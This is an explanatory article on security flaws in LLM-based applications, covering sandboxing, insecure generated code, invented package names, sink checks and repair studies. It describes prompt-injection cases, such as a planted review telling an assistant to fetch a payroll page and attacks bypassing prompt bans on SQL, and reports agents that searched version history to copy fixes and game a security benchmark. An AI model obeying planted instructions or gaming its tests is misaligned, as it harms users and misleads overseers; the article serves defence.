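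Twenty of the 41 flaws involve generated code or expressions. Generated queries and tool calls account for seven each, unsafe display of model output for four, and parsing for three. The vLLM flaw is counted under parsing, although it also involved something like `eval` running the model's text, so the count of twenty is slightly low for flaws of that kind.

These numbers are small, but they don't measure how many systems are exposed. A single record for LangChain can apply to every application built on the affected version. Flaws in applications that companies write for their own use rarely receive a CVE number. Ma and colleagues also left cases without enough evidence out of the 41, so their count is conservative even for open-source software.

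### Containers, virtual machines and empty environments

If an application must run unreviewed code, its developer can still choose where the code runs. Liu and colleagues recommend least privilege and isolation, and describe several ways to implement them.

The isolation method with the least overhead is to run the code as a separate process with limits on time, memory and the requests it can make to the operating system. On Linux, `setrlimit` and `seccomp` set these limits. A container also gives the process its own view of files and network connections, but it shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which puts another barrier between hostile code and the host, but it tends to use more memory and start more slowly. Some companies rent out cloud sandboxes, which run the code on the provider's machines.

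The type of sandbox matters less than what the developer puts inside it. A virtual machine protects very little if it contains the company's database password and can reach the company's network.

| Restriction | What it prevents | What the code can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Time and memory limits | A program that never ends and blocks the server | Read any file that its process may read |
| No access to the host's files | Changes to the application and its settings | Send out whatever data it has received |
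| No network | Sending data out, downloading more code, contacting internal services | Alter its data and return a false result |
| No stored credentials | Use of the company's database or cloud account | Misuse the files that the user uploaded |
| New sandbox for each task | Leftover changes that affect the next user | Cause harm during its own task |

Developers often forget that the code their application runs can reach its credentials. Liu and colleagues found that most of the applications kept their OpenAI account key in an environment variable, which any code in the same process can normally read. An attacker could steal the key and use it at the owner's expense.

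An application can keep generated code from affecting other users by running it in a fresh environment and then deleting that environment. One application did not do this, and on a copy of it the researchers changed the main program file so that every later visitor received a false answer. They also made the file record the keys that visitors entered, while the application otherwise worked as usual.

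The two protected applications in the study ran the generated code with Pyodide, a version of Python that runs in the user's browser. Liu and colleagues write that this "fundamentally resolves" the RCE flaw, and it does for the server, but Pyodide can also give Python code access to the surrounding page. A script generated from a planted instruction could then act on the site as the signed-in user. The developer should therefore run Pyodide in an isolated frame, as with previews of generated web pages. Pyodide also supports fewer libraries than ordinary Python and can be very slow to load the first time.

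Every restriction makes some legitimate task harder. Without a network connection, for example, a script can't install a missing library, so the developer has to guess which ones users will need. Auto-GPT's separate container for each run was safer than running code directly, but Liu and colleagues note that it was considerably less efficient. Sandboxes have also had security flaws, so operators need to keep them up to date.

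### What a sandbox lets through

A sandbox limits what code can reach, but it doesn't check whether the code handles the data inside correctly. Suppose a canteen manager uploads a spreadsheet of 1,000 sales and asks an assistant to tidy it and calculate the total. Forty rows have no price because a till was faulty. The model writes a script that deletes incomplete rows, saves the file and adds up the other 960. The total is too low, and the forty sales are gone from the file. The script stayed within the sandbox's limits and did roughly what the manager had asked.

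An attacker can use the same freedom. For example, a supplier might hide an instruction in a spreadsheet cell, and the model might then write a script that tidies the columns but also changes an account number, which looks like any other edit from outside the sandbox.

The application can keep such changes from becoming permanent by giving the script a copy of the file, keeping the original read-only, and showing the manager what has changed before replacing anything. In the canteen's case, a message that the file has shrunk from 1,000 rows to 960 would probably be enough, but a single altered account number is much easier to overlook.

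The output of a sandboxed program is still untrusted, so the application has to encode or sanitise it before adding it to a web page. If the output returns to the model, an instruction planted in it can also affect the next program the model writes.

Some tasks need access to live data. An assistant that corrects orders in a shop's database needs a login for that database, so the sandbox can protect the server but not the orders.

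## How often generated code is insecure, and why people accept it

An application that runs a model's code automatically can at least sandbox it. But when people ask an assistant for a program and run it or add it to a product, it usually gets the same permissions as code they wrote. They can test it first, but ordinary tests mostly check whether a program does its job, so they can miss security flaws.

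### The check that nobody requested

Suppose a developer asks for a Python function that returns a canteen's menu. The menus are text files in a folder, and the web page supplies the file name. The model writes:

```python
def read_menu(name):
    return open("menus/" + name).read()
```

A safer version compares the name with a list first:

```python
MENUS = {"monday.txt", "tuesday.txt"}

def read_menu(name):
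    if name not in MENUS:
        raise ValueError("No such menu")
    return open("menus/" + name).read()
```

Both versions return the same text for Monday and Tuesday. They differ only if a visitor changes the name in the request to one that starts with two dots and a slash, which means "the folder above". The first version then reads files outside the menu folder, perhaps including the application's passwords. This attack is called path traversal. The developer didn't mention hostile visitors, so the first version does everything they asked for and passes a test with real menus.

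OpenClaw, a popular AI agent program, had a path traversal flaw in code that the assistant Claude Code helped write. According to Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a public list of such cases, OpenClaw put names from outside the program directly into the paths of temporary files. An attacker who controlled a name could write files elsewhere on the machine.

Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) offers two explanations for why models leave out such checks: they learn from public code, much of it old and insecure, and their training rewards code that works. A secure and an insecure version often pass the same tests, as the two menu functions would. Veracode didn't test either explanation, but the second fits other researchers' findings on missing CSRF tokens.

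### Veracode's pass rates

Veracode also publishes some of the most widely quoted figures on insecure generated code. It sells code-scanning tools, so it benefits when companies worry about the problem.

Veracode's test has 80 tasks. In each one, the model completes a function from a comment that describes what the function should do but doesn't mention security. There are five tasks for every combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four flaws: SQL injection, XSS, weak cryptography and log injection, in which an attacker adds false entries to a program's log. Veracode's own scanner then checks the code for the flaw without running it.

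Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average pass rate of 56%, up from 55% in the first report a year earlier. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed 68% of the tasks, according to Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026). Nearly all the code was free of syntax errors. Three months later, Veracode (2026) announced an average of 62%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%.

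| Pass rate | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 56% | 62% |
| Best model | 68% | 73% |
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 84% |
| XSS | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 13% |

Veracode's published figures don't support its claim that the improvement came mainly from XSS. Each flaw accounts for a quarter of the tasks, so a three-point rise in XSS would add less than one point to the average. The four rates for October also average 50.5%, not 62%, probably because they include older models that aren't in the October ranking. The newest models may therefore avoid XSS much more often than 18% of the time, but the figures don't show how often.

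The best score has hardly changed in a year, although more models now come close to it. The company presents 73% as a record that beats a previous high of 68%, but Veracode (2025) had already reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini, and Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026), a summary of the July report, repeats that figure. The one-point difference is less than one task in a test of 80. In October, ten of the 18 ranked models scored above 60%, compared with four of 11 in July.

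Veracode has also changed its explanation for the weak XSS results. In the spring, it wrote that avoiding XSS requires following data through a program, which models do badly. In October, it called XSS the easiest flaw to fix through pattern recognition. The October pass rate was much lower for Java (31%) than for the other three languages (57% to 64%). Veracode suspects that models have learned from too much old Java code.

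The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026) points out that Veracode tested models without agents, other safeguards or human review. Veracode's rates measure how often models write flaws, not how often those flaws reach a finished product.

### Benchmarks that attack the program

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) gave models 392 tasks, each of which was to write a complete back end, the part of a web application that runs on a server. It tested whether each program worked, then attacked it with prepared exploits. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, wrote a working program in about 60% of the tasks. On average, the exploits succeeded against about half of the working programs. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are a poor guide to current models.

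BaxBench counts a program as insecure when an exploit succeeds, which proves that the program has a flaw. A different attack might have worked on the programs that withstood its exploits, so the share of insecure programs it reports is a minimum.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built SusVibes to test coding agents, which can read a whole project and edit several files. In each of its 200 tasks, which cover 77 types of vulnerability, the agent must add a feature to an open-source project. *Is AI Coding Safe?*, by Endor Labs, a company that sells security software, reports newer results on this benchmark. In March 2026, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.4 produced working solutions for 62.6% of the tasks and secure ones for 17.3%. Cursor with Gemini 3.1 Pro produced more working solutions (73.7%) but fewer secure ones (13.4%).

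SusVibes counts a solution as secure only if it works. About 28% of Codex's working solutions were secure, and about 18% of Cursor's. Endor Labs' claim that more than 80% of generated code introduces vulnerabilities is too strong for Codex, because many of the Codex solutions that weren't counted as secure didn't work.

The researchers also chose features that human programmers had originally implemented with a vulnerability, so those programmers would have scored zero on security. The results show that agents repeat many known human mistakes, but not that they make more mistakes than people do on ordinary work.

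Endor Labs found that some agents ignored their instructions and searched a project's version history for the later fix. Endor Labs added a check for this, since an agent that copies the fix gets a good security score without solving the problem.

### Why the rates differ

The measured failure rate depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Veracode's scanner found XSS in 85% of the relevant code in July, yet none of the fifteen applications in Tenzai's test had an exploitable XSS flaw. Many web frameworks encode text automatically, while an isolated function may need its own encoding code, so both results can be correct. Neither is a general failure rate for generated code.

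The measured rate of insecure code also depends on how flaws are detected. A scanner may flag a function even though another part of the program has already made the text safe, and it can miss a flaw that its rules don't describe. Testing with an exploit avoids such false alarms, but someone has to write the exploit and get the program running. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examines real applications made by vibe coding, which means building software by instructing an AI, often without reading the code. It uses several AI agents to audit the code, then a second stage to remove duplicates and validate the findings.

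The third difference is the prompt. Veracode gives no security hints, while Secure Code Warrior, which sells training in secure coding, tested several kinds of instruction. It used more than 30 models to build over 15,000 applications. Vague requests for security did little, but detailed rules reduced its risk score by up to 70%. The average reduction was about 54% for the stronger half of the models and 34% for the weaker half, even though the weaker models needed more help. The company has a commercial interest in this result because some of the rules are its own, but in the login experiment by Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, a summary of official guidelines also helped more than the word "secure".

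The two companies also rank models differently. Claude Opus 5.5 shares first place in Veracode's October test, while GPT-6 Luna shares seventh. In Secure Code Warrior's test without added rules, Luna has a better (lower) risk score than Opus, 19.4 compared with 43.6. Someone choosing between the two models by security score could therefore pick either one, depending on which test they used.

Comparisons with human programmers are even less certain. Secure Code Warrior found between 0.24 and 3.66 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines of generated code, depending on the model, and cites Stanford research that found about 0.08 in changes written only by people. By these figures, even the best model would produce about three times as many vulnerabilities per line as people do. However, the company notes that the methods differ. The models it tested built new applications, while the Stanford figure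 comes from changes that programmers submitted to projects.

### Flaws traced to AI tools

Benchmarks can't show how many of these flaws end up in released software. Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab tries to count them with its Vibe Security Radar. The project's own description, Vibe Security Radar, explains the method:

1. The system collects public reports of vulnerabilities and finds the change that repaired each one.
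2. It traces the repaired lines back to the change that introduced the flaw.
3. It searches that earlier change for an AI tool's signature, such as a co-author tag or a bot's email address.
4. A language model judges whether the signed change really caused the vulnerability.

Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports 74 confirmed cases, 14 of them critical and 25 of high severity. The Radar found about 18 cases in the second half of 2025 and 56 in the first three months of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports six in January, 15 in February and 35 in March 2026. A slightly later version of the public list, with data up to 24 March, contains 78 cases, 43 of them critical or high severity.

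The true number is almost certainly higher. Some tools leave no signature, and developers can remove the signatures that others leave. Code that GitHub Copilot suggests while a programmer types also leaves no trace. The Radar can't examine closed-source software or flaws that have no public fix. Infosecurity Magazine reports a researcher's estimate of 400 to 700 real cases, but this figure is extrapolated from the few that the team could identify.

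Signatures also distort comparisons between tools. Claude Code and Copilot account for most of the cases, but Hanqing Zhao, a researcher on the project, says this is partly because they leave the clearest signatures. The rise since January is also hard to interpret, because it could reflect worse code, more use of AI, more visible signatures or closer attention to a few projects. Five of the ten most recent entries in the March list concern OpenClaw.

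The 78 cases came from a search of 46,831 vulnerability reports. The system found a repair for 24% of the reports, and the 78 cases make up about 0.7% of that group. This small share doesn't show that AI tools are safe, because many of the other flaws may be in code that people wrote before the tools existed. To compare AI with human programmers, the researchers would also need to know how much of the code each had written.

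Zhao is also concerned that the same mistake can appear in many unrelated projects, because millions of developers use the same few models. An attacker who finds the mistake once can search thousands of public repositories for the same pattern. This concern applies even if AI code has no more flaws than human code.

### Packages that do not exist

Generated code can also be dangerous because of the software it depends on. Python programmers download most of their libraries from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers use npm. Anyone can publish a package on either registry under any unused name. When a model writes an installation command, it predicts a plausible package name, and sometimes no package with that name exists.

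When a model invents a package name, the installer normally reports an error, and the developer loses a few minutes. But an attacker can ask models common programming questions, collect the names they invent and publish a malicious package under one of them. The next developer who receives that name installs the attacker's package and sees no error that would expose the mistake. Installation can run the attacker's code with the developer's permissions, even if the developer never starts the finished program.

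The main study of invented package names is *We Have a Package for You!* by Spracklen and colleagues (2025). They used 16 models to generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Of the 2.23 million package names in the results, 19.7% referred to packages that didn't exist. The average rate was about 5% for commercial models and nearly 22% for models that anyone can download.

An attacker can exploit an invented package name only if a model produces it again for someone else. Spracklen and colleagues took prompts that had led to invented names and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases, the same name appeared every time, so an attacker wouldn't have to guess which names to register.

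The models in the study, which include GPT-4 and CodeLlama, date from 2023 and early 2024. Current models probably invent fewer package names. An agent that tries to install a missing package also gets an error and can correct itself, unless an attacker has already registered the name.

The security researcher Bar Lanyado showed in 2024 that people install such packages. Models kept recommending `huggingface-cli`, which didn't exist on PyPI, so he published an empty package under that name. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months. The name is a reasonable guess because Hugging Face offers a command with that name, but the package containing the command is called something else.

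### What reviewers notice

The rates above matter more because people don't reliably catch these mistakes. The best-known evidence is a Stanford study, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), in which Perry and colleagues gave 47 participants security-related programming tasks and let some of them use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code overall and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts tended to write more secure code.

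The model is long obsolete, and another experiment from the same period found little harm. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval and colleagues (2023) asked 58 students to program a shopping list in C, where small memory errors can become serious vulnerabilities. The students with an AI assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than those without one. The Stanford tasks included encryption and database queries, which require knowing which method is safe, so the two studies may have tested different skills.

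*Echoes of AI* (Borg et al., 2025) tested whether code written with AI is harder for other developers to extend later. Some of the 151 participants, most of whom were professional developers, added a feature to a Java application with or without AI. Others then extended the result without AI, and they didn't find the AI-assisted code significantly harder to work with. This is reassuring about maintenance, but the study didn't measure security.

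*Vibe Coding*, an article in the Italian magazine Panorama, describes a July 2026 study in which 44 professionals did security tasks with and without GitHub Copilot. Copilot improved some aspects of how the code worked but didn't significantly improve its security. The article doesn't report that Copilot made the code less secure. Many participants didn't notice that their solutions were still insecure.

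These studies support the claim that people often overlook insecure code, including professionals who know they are doing a security task. The evidence that an assistant makes a programmer's code less secure is weaker and doesn't settle the question. In everyday work, a developer may be thinking only about whether a feature works, such as whether a menu appears.

A missing check is also harder to notice than a wrong line. Every line of the first menu function is reasonable, so to find the flaw, a reviewer has to imagine a file name that no honest visitor would send. Generated code usually has tidy formatting and sensible variable names, which people may take as signs of care.

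The amount of code also makes review harder. According to Veracode, AI now writes about half of the code that developers submit in organisations that have adopted AI coding tools. An assistant can write several hundred lines in the time it takes a person to read twenty. Zhao recommends reviewing AI code as carefully as a junior developer's work, especially where it handles input or logins, but he concedes that the appeal of vibe coding is not having to read the code.

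### Scripts that run as administrator

System administrators often need short scripts to create accounts, move files or change a setting on hundreds of computers. They may run these scripts as root or as a domain administrator, accounts that can do almost anything. The scripts may never go through the scanners and reviews that a company uses for its products. The benchmarks are little help in judging these scripts, because Veracode's four languages don't include shell or PowerShell, which administrators usually use, and BaxBench tests only web back ends.

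An administrator might ask a model for a script that disables every account nobody has used for 90 days. The model writes a loop that checks each account's last sign-in date and disables the old ones. The script works on three test accounts, but some accounts in the company's real directory have no sign-in date, and the script treats a missing date as a very old one. It disables the accounts of employees who start on Monday and an account that runs the nightly backup, whose sign-ins the directory doesn't record. Nobody notices the backup has stopped until someone needs to restore a file. The directory would have rejected every change if an ordinary employee had run the same script.

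An insecure script can also look like a successful repair. When a program can't write to a shared folder, a quick solution is to let every user on the machine change every file in it:

`chmod -R 777 shared`

The error disappears, so the administrator has good reason to think the answer was right. But if the folder contains a script that the administrator runs every night, any user can now edit that script, and any changes they make will run with the administrator's rights.

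High privileges also make a planted instruction more damaging. If a programmer ran the script in LayerX's example on a laptop, the outside code it fetches would have only the programmer's rights, but if a domain administrator ran it, that code could reach every computer the administrator manages.

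## Where to place the check, and how well repairs work

Before a planted instruction does any harm, it enters the prompt, the model turns it into output, the application passes the output to an interpreter, and the result may travel over a network. A developer can put a check at any of these stages.

### Four places for a check

Suppose a canteen's assistant answers questions about the menu by fetching pages from the menu server. It also reads visitors' reviews, and one review contains an instruction to fetch the payroll page from another machine on the canteen's network.

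| Place | Example of a check | What it depends on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | An instruction to fetch only menu pages | The model following it, whatever else the prompt contains | The model follows the review instead |
| Model | A model trained to refuse such requests, or a second model that looks for planted instructions | The vendor's training | The request looks ordinary, or a new version of the model responds differently |
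| Application, at the sink | Code that compares the address with a fixed list just before the fetch | The developer choosing the right list and covering every path to the fetch | Another function fetches pages without the check |
| Network | A firewall that lets the assistant's server contact only the menu server | The attack needing a forbidden connection | The payroll page is on the menu server too |

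An instruction in the prompt takes a minute to write and needs no change to the application's code. In the TicketOracle experiment, it stopped every direct attack but did not stop the planted review on Llama. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian suggest similar instructions for other sinks, such as telling the model not to write HTML or queries that delete data, but only as a guardrail. A ban on HTML would not suit a chatbot that teaches web design, which has to write it.

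The choice of model matters, since two of the seven models in TicketOracle resisted every attack. But a developer can't inspect the reason for a refusal or rely on the next version of the model to refuse too. *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that defences in the prompt and in the model were both limited in real applications. Real applications were also more vulnerable than the ones used in research, so laboratory results for these defences may be too optimistic. Simple attack instructions worked better than complex ones.

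The ready-made filters that developers can buy or download don't cover every sink. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian reviewed the checks in Guardrails AI, a toolkit for filtering model inputs and outputs. One check was useful against harmful SQL, but most of their other attacks had no matching check.

At the sink, the canteen's code should convert the address to a standard form before comparing it with the list, because the same address can be written in several ways. For example, `localhost` and `127.0.0.1` normally both mean the machine itself. The code should also refuse redirects to other addresses. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian consider checks in the application the most important protection because they work whether or not the model complies.

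A firewall can still stop a forbidden request after the other three checks have failed. It does little against a script that runs in the user's browser, and little against a harmful database query, because the application has to contact its own database. A firewall between machines would not have protected TicketOracle, because the administration service ran on the same machine as the assistant and the requests never crossed the network. EchoLeak shows another limit, since the data left through a domain that Microsoft had permitted.

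### Why the sink matters most

The clearest comparison comes from the prompt-to-SQL experiments by Pedro and colleagues. When they added a ban on changing data to the prompt, their attack got around it in all twenty trials. A parser that allowed only `SELECT` queries stopped the same attack. The attacker could reword the request to get past the ban, but the parser checked only the resulting query.

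For the same reason, a check at the sink also works when there is no attacker. If a model omits the `WHERE` condition from an `UPDATE` command, there is no planted instruction for a classifier to find, but a check that allows only one row to change still cancels the command.

Developers can also test a check at the sink reliably. They can give it a harmful query directly, without a model, and the same code will treat that query the same way next year. Testing whether a model refuses a request is less reliable, because a model that refuses ten times may still comply the eleventh time.

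The evidence for this ranking is incomplete. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian compared models and prompts but did not test application or network checks, so their preference for checking in the application is a judgement. Pedro and colleagues used old models. The argument doesn't depend much on the success rates, though, because an attacker can keep trying new prompts even if the model nearly always refuses.

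A check at the sink needs a rule that code can apply. A list of addresses is such a rule, but no short rule separates harmful Python programs from harmless ones. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes AnyNode, an add-on for the image-generation program ComfyUI that runs Python code written by a model. Before running the code, AnyNode rejects it if it contains certain names, including `eval` and `open`. The researchers got the model to write a script that created a file on the machine by opening it through a different part of Python's standard library. Blocking that name too would leave others unblocked. For general programs, the developer therefore has to rely mainly on a sandbox and on limits to its network access.

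The check also has to come after the last change to the text, as with a sanitiser on a chat page. He and colleagues found that gpt-engineer, a tool that lets a model edit a project's files, did not follow this rule. It added the project folder to the start of every path the model supplied and assumed the file was therefore inside that folder. But the operating system resolves the two dots of a path traversal attack only when it opens the file, and the researchers used this to create a file outside the project. The tool should have resolved the path first and then checked where it led.

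### The LiLCVE collection

To see how well such flaws can be repaired, Ma and colleagues assembled LiLCVE, the dataset used for the counts in the section on remote code execution. They searched three vulnerability databases for flaws in the components listed on Huntr, a platform that pays people for finding flaws in AI software. Five researchers labelled each of the 2,888 records independently and discussed their disagreements. They kept 116 flaws, of which 41 can be exploited only if a model does something. The other 75 are in LLM software but can be exploited without a model.

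Twenty-one of the 41 flaws (51.2%) are rated critical. That is a higher share than among the other flaws the study examined, but the study's abstract and main text give different figures for the gap, so its size is unclear. Much of the gap probably arises because nearly half of the 41 let an attacker run code, which usually gets a high severity score. Severity scores also mainly describe what an attack could do, not how many people are exposed to it.

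Ma and colleagues then tested whether AI tools could repair the flaws. They combined five repair tools (OpenHands, SWE-agent, Aider, AutoCodeRover and Agentless) with each of four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2-Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.5), making 20 pairs. Each pair received the vulnerable program and a description of the flaw, but no hint about the official repair.

A repair counted as successful only if the application still built, withstood every attack in the tests and kept its normal functions. The researchers started from a known attack on each flaw and added variants, because a repair can block one attack and miss a slightly different one. They replayed fixed model outputs instead of asking a live model for new ones, which suits a test of whether the application handles harmful output safely.

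On average, a pair repaired 25.8% of the flaws that need a model. This table adds up the attempts of all 20 pairs. AutoCodeRover and Agentless work only on Python programs, so they attempted 35 of the 41 flaws.

| Use of the model output | Flaws | Repair attempts | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run as code or an expression | 20 | 400 | 135 (34%) |
| Run as a database query | 7 | 132 | 16 (12%) |
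| Choice of a tool or its parameters | 7 | 116 | 12 (10%) |
| Display on a page | 4 | 64 | 5 (8%) |
| Parsing | 3 | 60 | 33 (55%) |

Fifteen of the 20 pairs repaired none of the display flaws. There were only four such flaws, and the Python-only tools were tested on two of them, so a score of 0% can mean two failures. Still, 59 of the 64 attempts failed. Ma and colleagues suggest that an `eval` in the code is easy to find and replace, whereas a display repair has to remove only what is dangerous and keep the formatting that users want.

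The same pairs repaired an average of 36.6% of the 75 flaws that need no model, which is 10.8 percentage points more. The gap ranged from one point to 23. It was small for the most successful pair, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, which repaired 54% of the flaws that need a model and 56% of the others. The official repairs were also longer for flaws that need a model, with a median of 43 changed lines compared with 14. These flaws seem harder to repair, but the difference could shrink as models improve.

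Ma and colleagues also report a 15.5-point gap between repair scores for these flaws and for conventional ones. That comparison is weak because the conventional scores come mostly from public leaderboards for SWE-bench, a test of repairing ordinary bugs, where the tasks and often the tools' settings were different.

The overall average is low partly because it includes GPT-4o, a 2024 model that repaired about 10% of the flaws. The other three models averaged about 31%. A successful repair cost between seven cents and about ten dollars, so money was not a great obstacle. Developers will find it harder to tell which repairs work. In the most common type of failure, which made up 27% to 44% of a tool's failed attempts, the program worked normally but an attack still succeeded. A developer who ran only the ordinary tests would have accepted those repairs.

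### Two failed repairs

CVE-2024-12911 is a flaw in LlamaIndex, which passed a model's SQL directly to the SQLite database engine. SQLite's `ATTACH` command opens a second database file and creates it if it doesn't exist. An attacker who could influence the query could therefore create files on the machine.

A repair tool added a filter that rejected queries containing dangerous words. The filter blocked the attack, but it also blocked harmless queries that used one of those words as a name. For example, a table of emails might have a column called `attach` for the name of an attached file.

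LlamaIndex's developers instead used SQLite's authoriser, a function that the application supplies and SQLite calls while preparing a query. SQLite passes the function each action the query would take, such as reading a column or attaching a file, and the function allows or denies it.

| Query | Keyword filter | Authoriser |
|---|---|---|
| Read today's menu | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read the column named `attach` | Refused | Allowed |
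| Attach another database file | Refused | Refused |

A separate parser that permits only `SELECT` would also refuse the last query and allow the other two. The authoriser has the advantage of using SQLite's own interpretation of the query, whereas a separate parser might interpret an unusual query differently from SQLite.

The other case, CVE-2024-3402, is a stored XSS flaw in ChuanhuChatGPT, a web interface for chatting with models. ChuanhuChatGPT's developers had switched off the sanitiser in Gradio, the Python library for building web pages that the interface uses to display messages. Scripts in a model's HTML could therefore run in a user's browser.

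A repair tool added encoding to the loop that prepares messages for display, which blocked three variants of the attack. But if a message was already wrapped in the page's own HTML, the function returned it before the new encoding ran, so a fourth variant that used this path still worked. The official repair switched the sanitiser back on at the final display step, which every message passes through.

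Both cases favour a check at the sink, but the test can't show that the official repairs are complete, because the researchers kept only the attack variants that those repairs blocked. They also chose these two cases to illustrate the pattern. The code is better evidence for this placement, since one message path skips the encoding but every path goes through the final display.

### Tracing model output to a sink

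Developers have to find a sink before they can protect it, and a large application may have hundreds of places where text reaches an interpreter. An old technique for finding them is taint tracking, in which a tool marks text from an untrusted source as tainted and follows it through the program. If tainted text reaches a sink without an adequate check, the tool reports the path.

For the canteen's calculator, the path is short:

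```python
reply = ask_model(question)
formula = reply.strip()
answer = eval(formula)
```

The tool marks `reply` as tainted because it comes from a model. The second line removes spaces from both ends, which doesn't make the text safe, so `formula` is tainted too. The third line passes `formula` to `eval`, and the tool reports the path. If the developer replaces `eval` with an arithmetic parser, tainted text no longer reaches a sink.

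Traditional taint trackers mark what users type, and they can lose the trail when the text goes into a model and different text comes out. He and colleagues built TaintP2X to treat the model's output as a source in its own right. It works in three steps:

1. It searches the code for 97 known functions that return model output, and asks a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to recognise functions that developers have written around them.
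2. It follows the output forwards from these functions and works backwards from 236 functions that run code, query databases, open files or contact other machines. A complete connection is a possible flaw.
3. DeepSeek-V3 discards connections where outsiders can't influence the prompt or where the application already checks the text well enough.

TaintP2X found 27 of 35 known flaws, including CVE-2024-12911. LLMSmith found 17 and AgentFuzz found 7, but neither could analyse all the cases, so the comparison reflects coverage as well as accuracy.

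He and colleagues then ran TaintP2X on 4,772 open-source projects. Its first two steps produced 263 warnings, of which the researchers judged 95 to be real flaws. After the third step, 114 warnings remained, and 78 were real. About one in three of the full tool's warnings was therefore false, compared with nearly two in three without the third step. The third step also removed some real flaws. The researchers report that the full tool missed four, but the count of real flaws fell by 17, from 95 to 78.

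The researchers sent 40 reports to developers, who confirmed seven flaws and fixed five of them. The unconfirmed flaws may also be real, since maintainers of open-source projects often don't reply, but most of the results depend on the researchers' own judgement.

TaintP2X analyzes a program without running it, so it can flag a path that a setting blocks in practice. It can also miss code that a program loads or creates while running. It supports only Python, and its sinks don't include display in a browser, so it would probably have missed the flaw in ChuanhuChatGPT.

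AgentFuzz avoids false alarms by attacking the running application. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, used it on 20 popular open-source agents and found 34 exploitable, previously unknown flaws in 14 of them. By publication, 23 CVE numbers had been assigned. Testers must get each application running first, and a search that finds no attack doesn't prove that none exists.

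Both methods look for tainted text at known sinks, so they don't cover other kinds of damage. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* describes AgentDoS, a tool that looks for prompts that make an agent use up its resources, for example by never releasing memory. It found 36 flaws in 16 of 20 agents. An agent can run out of memory without executing any of an attacker's code, so a search for paths to `eval` would not find these flaws.

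### Reviewing a script before someone runs it

When someone asks a model for a script and runs it directly, no application checks the output before it reaches the interpreter, so the person or their employer has to supply the checks. Few people will follow a long procedure for a script that renames holiday photos, but one is worthwhile for a script that has wide permissions or makes changes that are hard to undo.

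The administrator's script from the previous section was meant to disable accounts unused for 90 days, but it also disabled new employees' accounts and the backup account because they had no sign-in date. A company could, for example, put this script through six steps, starting with the quick automatic ones.

#### 1. Fix the format of the output

The safest format contains no program at all. The model returns a short request, and a script that the company has already tested carries it out:

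`{"action": "disable_unused_accounts", "days": 90}`

A few lines of code can reject unknown actions and unreasonable numbers, but somebody has to write and maintain a script for every action. The code also misses a valid request for the wrong thing, such as 60 days instead of 90.

If the task needs a new script, the company can require a single file, a list of the libraries it uses, and a preview mode that lists the changes without making them. However, the preview mode is also generated code, so it may not work correctly.

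#### 2. Run static analysis

A scanner usually runs in seconds and can recognise a download from an outside address, a password in the code or a command that opens a folder to every user. Someone has to sort the real warnings from the false ones, and people who see too many false ones may start to ignore all warnings.

A scanner would probably find nothing wrong with the administrator's script, because the script is meant to disable accounts. The company could ask a second model to review the script, and that model may notice the missing date. But *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (Basic and Giaretta, 2026), a review of 102 studies, warns that models can overlook real vulnerabilities and report ones that don't exist, so a second model's approval is not enough.

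#### 3. Test difficult cases

The script worked on three test accounts because all three had a sign-in date. A better set of tests would include a new employee's account, an account that only a program uses, and an account last used exactly 90 days ago. A person needs to decide the expected result of each test in advance.

Writing these tests takes time and knowledge of the directory. If the same model writes both the script and the tests, it may overlook the same case in both. For scripts that handle text from outsiders, some tests should also include hostile input, because many failed repairs in LiLCVE passed the tests of normal functions.

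#### 4. Try it on a copy

The administrator then runs the script on a recent copy of the whole directory and compares the result with the original. If they expected about 50 disabled accounts and the script disabled 180, something is wrong. The comparison can reveal a mistake nobody thought to test for, because the real data contains unusual accounts that an invented sample would lack.

A copy requires storage and effort, and it contains the same personal data as the original, so it needs the same protection. The trial environment must not hold passwords for the live system, or a mistake could reach the real accounts. The trial also misses effects outside the copy, so it can show that the backup account is disabled but not that tonight's backup will fail.

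#### 5. Ask someone to approve the changes

A second person should see the script and the list of changes from the trial. Reading "disable `nightly-backup`" in the list takes less skill than finding the faulty condition in the code. That person's approval should apply to that exact version of the script, and the administrator should repeat the trial if anyone edits the script or the directory has changed much since.

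Approval takes two people's time and delays the work. It also becomes less useful with repetition. He and colleagues point out that tired or inattentive reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and reviewers in the studies above often felt more confident in generated code than they should have. A reviewer may skim a list of 180 accounts, so it helps to put the unusual ones, such as those without a sign-in date, at the top.

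#### 6. Keep a log

The company should keep the prompt, the model's name, the approved script, the names of the people who approved and ran it, and a record of every change, including the old value. An administrator can then use the old values to re-enable the accounts the script disabled, without guessing which ones they were.

A log takes up storage, may contain sensitive data, and is useful only if somebody reads it. It doesn't prevent the first mistake. The directory itself should log changes, because a faulty script may also misreport what it did. In TicketOracle, for example, only the server's log showed whether the blind requests had worked.

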